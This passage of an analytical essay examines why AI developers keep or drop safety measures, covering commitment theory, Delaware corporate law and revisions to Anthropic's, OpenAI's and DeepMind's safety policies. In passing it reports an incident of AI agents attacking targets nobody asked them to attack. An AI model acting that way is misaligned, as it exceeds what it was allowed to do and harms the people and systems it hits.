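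A stronger point for Haynes and Gawande is that many Ontario teams may not really have used the checklist. Nearly all of the 97 large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial on the study, found those figures hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Similarly, after England mandated the checklist early without much support, hospitals documented it almost everywhere but used it meaningfully only in some places.

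Hospitals that received more help did better. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, while others in the state saw no such change. Urbach and Dimick argue that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme were probably improving anyway, and that the state as a whole showed no effect. This objection applies less to Scotland, where the programme covered every acute surgical hospital. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6% relative fall in deaths there, with no similar trend among non-surgical patients. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, so other parts may have contributed to the fall.

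Neither camp in the debate thinks that a hospital's report of 100% compliance shows that patients are safer. Similarly, if an engineer raised the hypothetical chatbot filter's blocking threshold until the filter blocked almost nothing, the developer could still truthfully report that it had read 100% of answers.

Research on other health programmes suggests that even when staff really do adopt a programme, their use of it tends to weaken. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman et al., 2012) reviewed 125 studies of what happened after the initial rollout. About half relied on self-reports. Few measured continued use rigorously, and only a small number of those found that staff had kept up the whole programme or still followed it closely.

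### Methods that stayed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread and has lasted because it improved the product. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method's success is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to methods that customers dislike or don't notice.

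Safety classifiers are a better test because they actually do what the invented filter does, and they mostly protect people other than the customer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version required 23.7% more computing. In early 2026, the company reported about 1% for the next version. Most of the saving came from running a light check on every exchange and a more computationally demanding one only on those that looked suspicious. Anthropic had put classifiers into its products before this improvement, so the reduced computing needs do not explain why it adopted them, but they do remove one of the best arguments for taking them out.

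The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a filter, but can't as easily restore knowledge that the model never acquired. Later managers at Moonshot can't undo the removal for this model, but the company will have to repeat it for the next one.

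Moonshot also sacrificed little by taking this precaution. The previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up part of a large improvement without taking away anything its customers already had. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) notes that in early December the model led open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. However, a model that scores 81% on a hacking test can still do a lot of damage, and a method may survive partly because developers give up so little to use it.

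### Why organizations let working methods go

One cause is that people rarely see what a safety method achieves. At Ontario's average death rates, a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would expect 1.4 deaths a year without the checklist and 1.3 with it. Even if the whole difference were real, the surgeon could never notice it from experience, but would notice the time spent on the checklist every day. The watermark would mainly have benefited teachers and readers. They supported it four to one in a survey, but any loss of users would have shown up in OpenAI's revenue.

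Safety methods also tend to burden people who had no part in developing them. Researchers at OpenAI built the watermark, but the teams responsible for ChatGPT's growth would have had to explain a drop in use. Hospitals and injured workers would have gained most from the saw brake, but manufacturers would have had to redesign their saws and pay for a licence. Better engineering can reduce this burden, as it did for the classifiers. Otherwise, someone senior enough to answer for both the benefit and the burden has to decide, preferably by a fixed date. OpenAI debated its watermark for years and released one about two months after the EU's requirement took effect.

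Someone must also remain responsible after the launch. South Carolina's hospitals could turn to coaches and to colleagues at other hospitals, while a coordinator in Ontario mainly had to report whether the team had completed the form. The evidence for this cause comes almost entirely from medicine. None of the AI cases here shows a developer adopting a method and then quietly letting it weaken. This may seldom happen, or outsiders may have had no way of noticing it.

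Whether anyone can notice that a safety method has lapsed depends on who is allowed to check. Ontario's hospitals graded themselves, but outsiders can check a watermark unusually easily if the developer shares its detector. A regulator could ask ChatGPT for a hundred psychology passages of about 300 words each and run them through OpenAI's detector. About 95 would test positive if the watermark was on, and about one if it was off.

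## What makes a safety promise binding

Until the EU's rule took effect, OpenAI could delay its text watermark indefinitely. A developer can give up this freedom in advance by promising, for example, not to release a model until an outside evaluator has approved it. Whether the promise still restrains the company at launch depends more on where it was written down than on how sincerely the company's leaders meant it.

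A commitment is a step that changes what a company can do later, or what it would lose by doing it, so that keeping a promise remains its best choice even when it would otherwise prefer to break it. An intention doesn't do this, because a chief executive may fully intend to wait for the evaluator and then change their mind without penalty. "We expect all our models to pass outside evaluation" is only a prediction, which turns out to be wrong if the company releases a model that failed. Announcing a plan publicly is closer to a commitment because the company risks embarrassment if it drops the plan, but it binds the company only to the extent that people notice the change and penalize it.

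### Why an honest promise may not last

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has second thoughts and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free, so his promise does not persuade the kidnapper. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something that would ruin him if it came out. The confession makes the promise believable because the kidnapper could reveal it if the victim talked.

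Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same difficulty in public policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is worth building expensive dams to protect them. If people were sure the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will protect existing houses, so they build there, and the government builds the dams. The government makes a sensible choice at each moment and ends up with a worse result. Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases like this, where the best plan to announce is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes.

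The mathematics needs only two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ people's decisions, and S the benefit to society. A government that chooses p₂ when the second period arrives treats x₁ as settled and solves:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0

If it could choose p₂ at the start and stick to it, it would solve:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) + ∂S/∂p₂ + (∂x₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

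The additional term is the effect that expecting the later policy has on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the value of those decisions. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses that people would not have built. The two solutions agree only if expectations don't affect the earlier decisions or those decisions don't matter.

An AI developer faces the same problem. Suppose it promises to wait for the evaluator, which will cost it $100 million, and the promise will attract researchers and customers worth $300 million if people believe it. Making and keeping the promise is then worth $200 million. But once the researchers have joined and the customers have signed, the company keeps the $300 million even if it breaks the promise, and breaking it saves $100 million. If people foresee this, they stay away and the company gets nothing, so it would be $200 million better off if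 it could not break its promise. The company profits from a promise it will not keep only if people don't foresee this.

This problem can arise without bad faith. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where interests don't clash. A company that expects to recruit and sell for decades may keep its word to protect its reputation. That motive weakens if its leaders believe the next model will decide the race, because a good reputation is of little use to a company that has already lost.

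### Three tests

Three questions show how firmly a promise binds: who can change it, who can enforce it, and what a breach costs. They can be put into one condition, which is a simplification but shows how the answers interact. Let B be what the company gains by releasing a model without the evaluator's pass. Let K be the cost of lawfully changing the promise first, q the chance that someone enforces it after a breach, and C the company's loss if they do. The promise holds only if

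B < K and B < qC

Suppose an early release is worth $50 million to a company, and the penalty for breaking a safety promise is $400 million. If the chance of enforcement is 10%, the expected penalty is $40 million, and breaking the promise pays. Raising the chance to 50% makes the expected penalty $200 million, and a breach no longer pays. But if the chief executive can delete the promise in an afternoon at almost no cost, the company will do that instead and avoid the penalty, however large it is.

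All three tests work only if people can recognize a breach. A company that promises "no release until an outside evaluator has passed the model" could still call a launch to a million users a preview, or treat an updated model as one that has already passed. The promise therefore can't bind anyone until someone defines "release", "model" and "passed".

### One promise in six places

The table places this promise in six settings. The entries on bylaws and certificates follow Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*.

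| Where the promise stands | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's speech | The chief executive or a successor | Usually nobody | Embarrassment, perhaps some departures |
| Published policy | Management or the board | Usually nobody, unless a law makes the company follow it | Embarrassment, plus any legal penalty |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | The other party | Damages or a court order |
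| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the directors alone | Shareholders, if the bylaw is valid | A court order |
| Certificate, with the evaluator's consent required through a special share | The board, a majority of the stock and the evaluator | The evaluator and other shareholders | A court order to stop the release |
| Statute | The legislature | Usually a regulator or attorney general | Fines or a court order |

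A published policy is more precise than a speech and easier to check, but the company still controls it. The investment firm Variant observes in *AI Governance* that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company amend it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Variant invests in start-ups, so its admission that stronger constraints on changing a policy make a company harder to finance goes against its interest in recommending them.

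A contract binds a company only as long as the other party is willing to enforce it. A business customer that had insisted on outside evaluation might waive it in return for a discount. Delaware law can also limit such contracts, because directors are supposed to manage the company and a contract can take too much of that job away from them. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, ruled on an investment bank that had agreed to get its founder's written consent before taking 18 kinds of action, from adopting a budget to paying a dividend. Judge Laster distinguished commercial contracts, such as a loan that restricts dividends, from arrangements for governing the company. A governance arrangement was invalid outside the certificate of incorporation if it removed the directors' judgment "in a very substantial way". In *Wagner v. BRP*, another 2024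 case, a Delaware court likewise held that a consent clause might be valid in a commercial agreement but invalid in a governance agreement.

Three months after the *Moelis* ruling, lawmakers introduced a bill to undo most of its effect. Under the resulting section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, a company may agree with a current or future shareholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. That person or body apparently need not be the shareholder, so it could be an evaluator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It* explains that such a contract may contain only terms that the company's certificate of incorporation could lawfully have contained. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court reversed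 the *Moelis* ruling on 20 January 2026. The court did not decide whether the agreement was valid. It found that the plaintiff had sued too late, almost nine years after the signing, because the bank could have put the same terms into its certificate, as Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* recounts. A developer can therefore promise a shareholder that it will wait for an evaluator's consent, but most shareholders lose money from the delay, which gives them a strong incentive to release the company from its promise.

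Bylaws are less firm than they look, because they are easy to change and limited in what they may require. In 2008 a pension fund proposed a bylaw that would have made the software company CA reimburse shareholders who got their candidates elected to the board. Jacobs (2008), in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, wrote for Delaware's Supreme Court that bylaws properly define how a board makes decisions and should not dictate specific business decisions. The proposal was procedural enough for shareholders to vote on, but the court found it unlawful because shareholders' bylaws may not stop directors from fulfilling their fiduciary duties (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, 2008). Delaware's legislature has since expressly allowed reimbursement bylaws, but the general limit remains.

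A bylaw that forbids releasing a model unless the evaluator has passed it would dictate a business decision and might well fail in court. A bylaw that forbids the board to vote on a release until it has read the evaluator's report would have a much better chance of being upheld, but the directors could read a damning report and release the model anyway.

Under the Delaware Code, a company's certificate of incorporation may limit the directors' powers, and most of its provisions may depend on a decision by an outside person or body. The company could therefore add a clause that requires the evaluator's pass before release. Removing the clause would require an amendment, which shareholders cannot start by themselves, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*. But founders who sit on the board and hold most of the votes may be able to pass the amendment quickly, and a clause that merely names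 the evaluator gives the evaluator no say in whether the clause is removed.

A company can make removal harder in two ways. Its certificate can require a larger majority, say 80%, and under section 242 of the Delaware Code shareholders can then repeal that requirement only by the same majority. Or the company can issue the evaluator the only share in a separate class, with a veto over releases. An amendment that harmed the special rights of that class would then need the evaluator's approval. Laster mentions such a "golden share" as a lawful way to get most of what the bank's founder wanted. Anthropic's trust holds a single share of this general kind, for electing directors.

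Even this protection can fail. The advertising company The Trade Desk had a clause requiring a two-thirds vote, but a Delaware court let it move its legal home to Nevada by a simple majority because the clause did not mention such moves, Variant reports. A careful drafter would cover moves and mergers as well as amendments. Laster also warns that a certificate can't override the mandatory parts of Delaware law, and that some restrictions on a board may be invalid even in a certificate. Under section 124 of the Delaware Code, an act is not void merely because the company lacked the power to do it, though a shareholder can ask a court to prevent it. A court order can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the evaluator needs advance notice of every release.

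A statute avoids most of these problems. The company can't amend it or escape it by moving its legal home to Nevada, and enforcement doesn't depend on a shareholder being willing to sue. A statute can also bind rivals, which reduces B, because a company that waits no longer loses its place to one that doesn't. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, requiring both teams to be completely safe left both better off and didn't change which one won. But a legislature can repeal a statute, and a company may find it cheaper to lobby for repeal than to comply.

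### What exactly the company promises

Promises about outcomes cover what people care about. But if a company promised "Our models will never help anyone build a biological weapon", outsiders would probably learn of a breach only after an attack, and even then the company could dispute that its model had made the difference. A promise about procedure is easier to check, because the evaluator either passed the model before the release date or did not. However, a company can keep a procedural promise without making anyone safer, just as Ontario's hospitals may have reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist without making patients safer.

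The evaluator promise sets a procedure, but it also gives the evaluator the power to block a bad result. If the company had promised only to consult an evaluator, it could ignore any objections and proceed. Variant recommends that companies put measurable promises like this in their certificates, including one to deploy frontier models only after a named safety evaluation.

Promises also differ in whether they depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's policy contains a conditional promise, which Variant quotes: if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". An unconditional promise is hardest to keep when a rival pulls ahead, because B is then at its highest. A conditional promise is easier to believe, since the company doesn't claim it would accept losing to a rival. A promise to wait as long as a competitor does also gives that competitor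 a reason to wait, whereas a competitor may treat an unconditional promise as an opportunity to take the lead.

If a company can relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone when the danger is greatest. The word "may" in OpenAI's clause lets the company decide whether to respond and how far to go. A stricter clause would let an outside body judge whether the rival's safeguards were weaker, and would allow the company to relax only the safeguard in question. Delaware law would permit such a clause in a certificate of incorporation, where a provision can depend on an outsider's findings.

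### The case for staying flexible

Discretion cannot give policymakers the benefit of having people believe in advance what they will do. Kydland and Prescott made this point in their 1977 work on time inconsistency. Before then, defenders of discretion in monetary policy could argue strongly that policymakers didn't need to be bound to a good rule, because they could follow it anyway and stop when it ceased to be good (Fischer, 1988). But Kydland and Prescott made their case for policymakers who already know the effects of their actions. AI developers don't know the effects of theirs, and what they learn next year may show that this year's rule was a mistake.

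A rule that names a specific safety method can do harm once that method is outdated. If Anthropic had written the first version of its safety classifiers into its certificate of incorporation, it would have needed a shareholder vote to adopt the far cheaper version that followed. An obsolete test is worse than an expensive one, because a company can pass it and truthfully say that it has kept its promise. Weiss adds in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion to favour safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, but this discretion does not restrain directors who don't want to be careful.

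Product regulators can require a result without prescribing the method. The proposed American rule for table saws limited how deeply the blade could cut a test probe and let manufacturers choose how to stop the blade. Nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe the way an inspector measures a cut. The alternative is to specify who decides and by what procedure, requiring that the evaluator approve the model but letting it use whatever methods it considers best at the time.

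This largely answers the objection about obsolete methods, but it makes the choice of evaluator very important. A company that can pick a new evaluator for each model will be tempted to look for the most lenient one. A fixed evaluator may go out of business, fall behind the science or come to depend on the company's fees, so the promise needs a rule for replacing it. Whoever chooses the replacement controls how strictly the promise is applied. Evaluators may also lack competence. Weiss argues that independent guardians may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's insiders but also know less about its products. An evaluator with a veto and poor judgment could block a harmless model for months, or approve a dangerous one and make it look safe.

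The procedure can become obsolete too. A promise about release does not cover models that the company uses only internally, and these could become the main danger. The company therefore needs a way to amend its rules, but should not be able to use it under the pressure of a particular launch. One solution is to let changes apply only to models whose training has not yet begun. Patent law works on a similar principle. Kydland and Prescott note that once an invention exists, society would gain by cancelling its patent, but inventors who expected this would invent less. A government can shorten patents on future inventions without breaking its word to existing patent holders. Under this restriction, a developer could update its rules as the science advanced, but could not drop them for a finished model that had just failed its evaluation. The restriction would do little to stop the company from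 weakening its rules slightly before training each new model.

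## How developers have rewritten their own safety policies

A company can weaken its safety rules before each new model without breaking them, as long as it follows its own procedure for changing them. When it changes a published policy this way, it mainly faces internal argument and outside criticism. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example, because the company has kept every version online since 2023 and logs its changes. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and found developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice.

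### Three versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its safety policy on AI safety levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level sets the safeguards required for a given degree of danger. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself. Before training one, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights against criminals and other non-state attackers. Before Anthropic could deploy it, leading experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

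Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It aimed for warning tests that would go off at a sixth of the dangerous level, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better techniques). It would repeat the tests each time effective compute had grown fourfold. A model just below the warning level at one test would then be at no more than two-thirds of the dangerous level at the next.

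| Version | When Anthropic has to stop | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | When safeguards for the next level are not ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2 (October 2024) | When a model in training needs security that is not yet in place | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3 (February 2026) | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched | Whether Anthropic has to stop at all |

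All three versions let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could advise against a change but not block it. From version 2 on, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the changes.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment to pause but loosened many of the requirements around it. The company no longer had to use tests specified in advance, but it had to argue in writing that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, and treat the model as dangerous if it could not. The policy also lengthened the interval between regular tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one field to establish the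 margin. Doubling the interval after missing it looks bad, but Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, and the explanation that testing every three months led to rushed tests is plausible.

A smaller change deserves more suspicion because of its timing. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company first put ASL-3 into force that same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its filters. That may be right, but the model that needed the standard was almost certainly trained by then. A rule limiting changes to future training runs would have kept that model under the original standard.

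Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the general duty to pause. The safeguards that would keep risk low became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. If Anthropic defends going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

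According to Rost, accountability requires that others can see what someone does, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences. Version 3 let outsiders see more and gave them more opportunities to demand reasons, but it removed the most severe consequence.

The remaining duties to delay apply only to models that could greatly speed up top research teams. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must hold its own back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also hold back if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own safeguards are worse. It has no duty to delay in a close race against a careless rival. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader has the most reason to cut its precautions in that situation, so the policy now requires caution roughly where their model already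 predicts it.

Anthropic has amended version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July, still has the sentence about not committing unilaterally.

### What Anthropic had promised

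Both sides have understated Anthropic's original promise. Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and later led the work on version 3 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, agrees that the escape clause was there "from day one" and adds that the pause was only implicit and "promised nowhere".

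The text of version 1 supports neither claim. The word "implicitly" comes from Anthropic's announcement of the policy. The policy itself reads, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures", and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, also describes it as a commitment to pause. The exception in version 1 covered a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, that was about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have used it only in consultation with governments. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Anthropic introduced the broad exception for rivals 13 months later, in a footnote to version 2. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in early 2024 because of the policy was therefore relying on a firmer promise than the one in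 force a year later.

### The case for dropping the pause, and the replies

Anthropic's reasons, as the policy and Karnofsky give them, amount to five premises:

1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
3. A lone pause would not move governments, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous.
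4. A rule with drastic consequences distorts the judgments that trigger it.
5. Public goals that are ambitious but achievable get more safety work done than requirements nobody knows how to meet.

It is hard to dispute that the danger depends on what every developer does, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* does not dispute it. But version 2 of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic conceded in version 3 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the rule and used the exception if that situation arose.

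Karnofsky considered that option and thought it defensible, but rejected it for two reasons. Staff would have had two incompatible plans, one for goals they could reach and one for safeguards they could not. He also expected that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. But removing the commitment in advance may teach the same lesson, which weakens the second reason. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, GovAI similarly warned that many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may copy this change too.

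A company that paused alone might hand the lead to careless companies, depending on how rivals responded, and economists' models disagree about that response. Karnofsky is confident that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, though he does not name them. Critics can answer that Anthropic made pausing harder for itself. In 2023 it promised to keep its finances ready for a pause, but in version 2 of its safety policy it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". By October 2026, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a company could not keep both a promise to stop and a promise to grow fast enough to justify its share price. Anthropic could reply that a developer with much less computing power would not be at the frontier, where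 its restraint would matter.

The point about ambiguous evidence comes from experience. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks that a company that stopped during it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. But precautionary rules are meant for this period, since they are unnecessary once the danger is obvious. Version 2 required Anthropic to act as though a model were dangerous if it could not show otherwise. One reader, in a comment quoted under Karnofsky's post, minded the broken commitment less than what he saw as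 shirking responsibility for the lack of regulation.

Karnofsky writes that the rule put him under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would trigger the next safety level. That level would probably have required the company to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would need that protection within two years. Finding that a model had those abilities could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". Even so, he does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

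This testimony deserves weight because an employee gains little by admitting that commercial pressure influenced safety judgments. The company's log also supports it. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The pressure also shows that the rule had force, and it is an equally good reason to give the judgment to someone with no stake in the outcome. Version 3 does this only to a small extent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve most Risk Reports, and the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers the most capable class of models and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many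 of the nonprofits that could do the work may depend on donations from Anthropic's staff. He also worries that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer who had seen its secrets.

The main evidence on whether achievable goals work better comes from the safety classifiers. Karnofsky says that researchers gave them priority largely because the policy created pressure to make models resist misuse. This pressure explains why Anthropic adopted the classifiers when they still needed nearly a quarter more computing, before that figure fell. The case is good evidence that a written policy can keep a method in use despite the extra computing it needs, but weaker evidence for version 3, because the success came under a policy that threatened a pause. Karnofsky believes that most of the pressure arose because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed the goal. He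 expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough from now on, but calls this an open question.

The first results came in April 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals measure whether Anthropic did the work, so meeting them doesn't show how much safer its models became.

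*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* explains the whole history more simply by pointing out that each loosening came at a higher valuation. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published version 1 and $380 billion in the month of version 3. But the valuation rose throughout, so any change, including a stricter one, would have come at a higher valuation. We therefore can't tell from timing alone whether the company was responding to commercial pressure or, as Karnofsky says, learning from design flaws. The two explanations also overlap, because the flaw he describes most vividly is that obeying the rule would have hurt the business.

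Karnofsky began pushing for the new version of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and cites the effort as proof that the company can't revise its policy at will. Such a delay would at least keep a company from rewriting its rules in the week of a launch. But the written procedure doesn't require one, and he hopes future revisions will meet less friction.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

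OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The newer version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit when OpenAI can adjust its requirements, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

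Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later, but its change was more controversial because it had started from a firmer promise.

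One developer's use of such a clause can also trigger another's. If a developer relaxes a safeguard because of a careless rival, its own model may then count as a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which allows the next developer to relax too. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would slow this process. Public acknowledgement would also help, since outsiders could at least see the process begin.

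### Pacing the frontier, alone or together

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped the pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarizes his two reasons: AI systems across the industry, including at Anthropic, had begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

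The essay weakens Karnofsky's forecast of a long grey zone, at least for Anthropic's own leadership. By September, Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough to ask the whole industry to slow down, though this does not show that governments would have accepted it as grounds for action. In a passage that Ball quotes, he also conceded that although the Anthropic reports on which version 3 relies run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy was to give outside evaluators permanent access, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported as a decision already made.

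Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone. Mowshowitz concludes from its October prospectus that it will accept the evaluators on its own but considers the rest of the plan worthless unless the whole industry joins in. In his reading, the prospectus also shows that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns in it that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to develop such AI.

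The stock market listing may make it even harder for Anthropic to hold back. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that some critics question whether the company can stay true to its founding mission. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands may cloud the company's judgment on safety decisions that could lower the share price, such as delaying the release of a risky model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that if the price reacts to such a decision, investors will have reason to pressure the company.

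Before he rang the opening bell at Nasdaq on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". According to NPR, he said the company would not yield to business or political pressure. Because he did not make the promise conditional on what rivals do, it went further than the July version of the policy, in which Anthropic declined to commit itself unilaterally, and further than the prospectus as Mowshowitz reads it. It is also easier to abandon, because he made it only in a speech.

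In his second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic was now asking lawmakers to require all developers to accept a kind of restraint that it had declined to adopt alone.

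## How far developers have kept their voluntary pledges

A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can revise it openly, as Anthropic did with its duty to pause. It can also leave the wording unchanged and fail to do what it promised, which outsiders are less likely to notice. Several groups have tried to measure how often developers fall short of their voluntary pledges, which are public promises that the law doesn't require.

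### The White House pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their pledges.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the White House text. The pledge to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence for a yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of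 company and question and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Pledge | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full credit |
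| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do |
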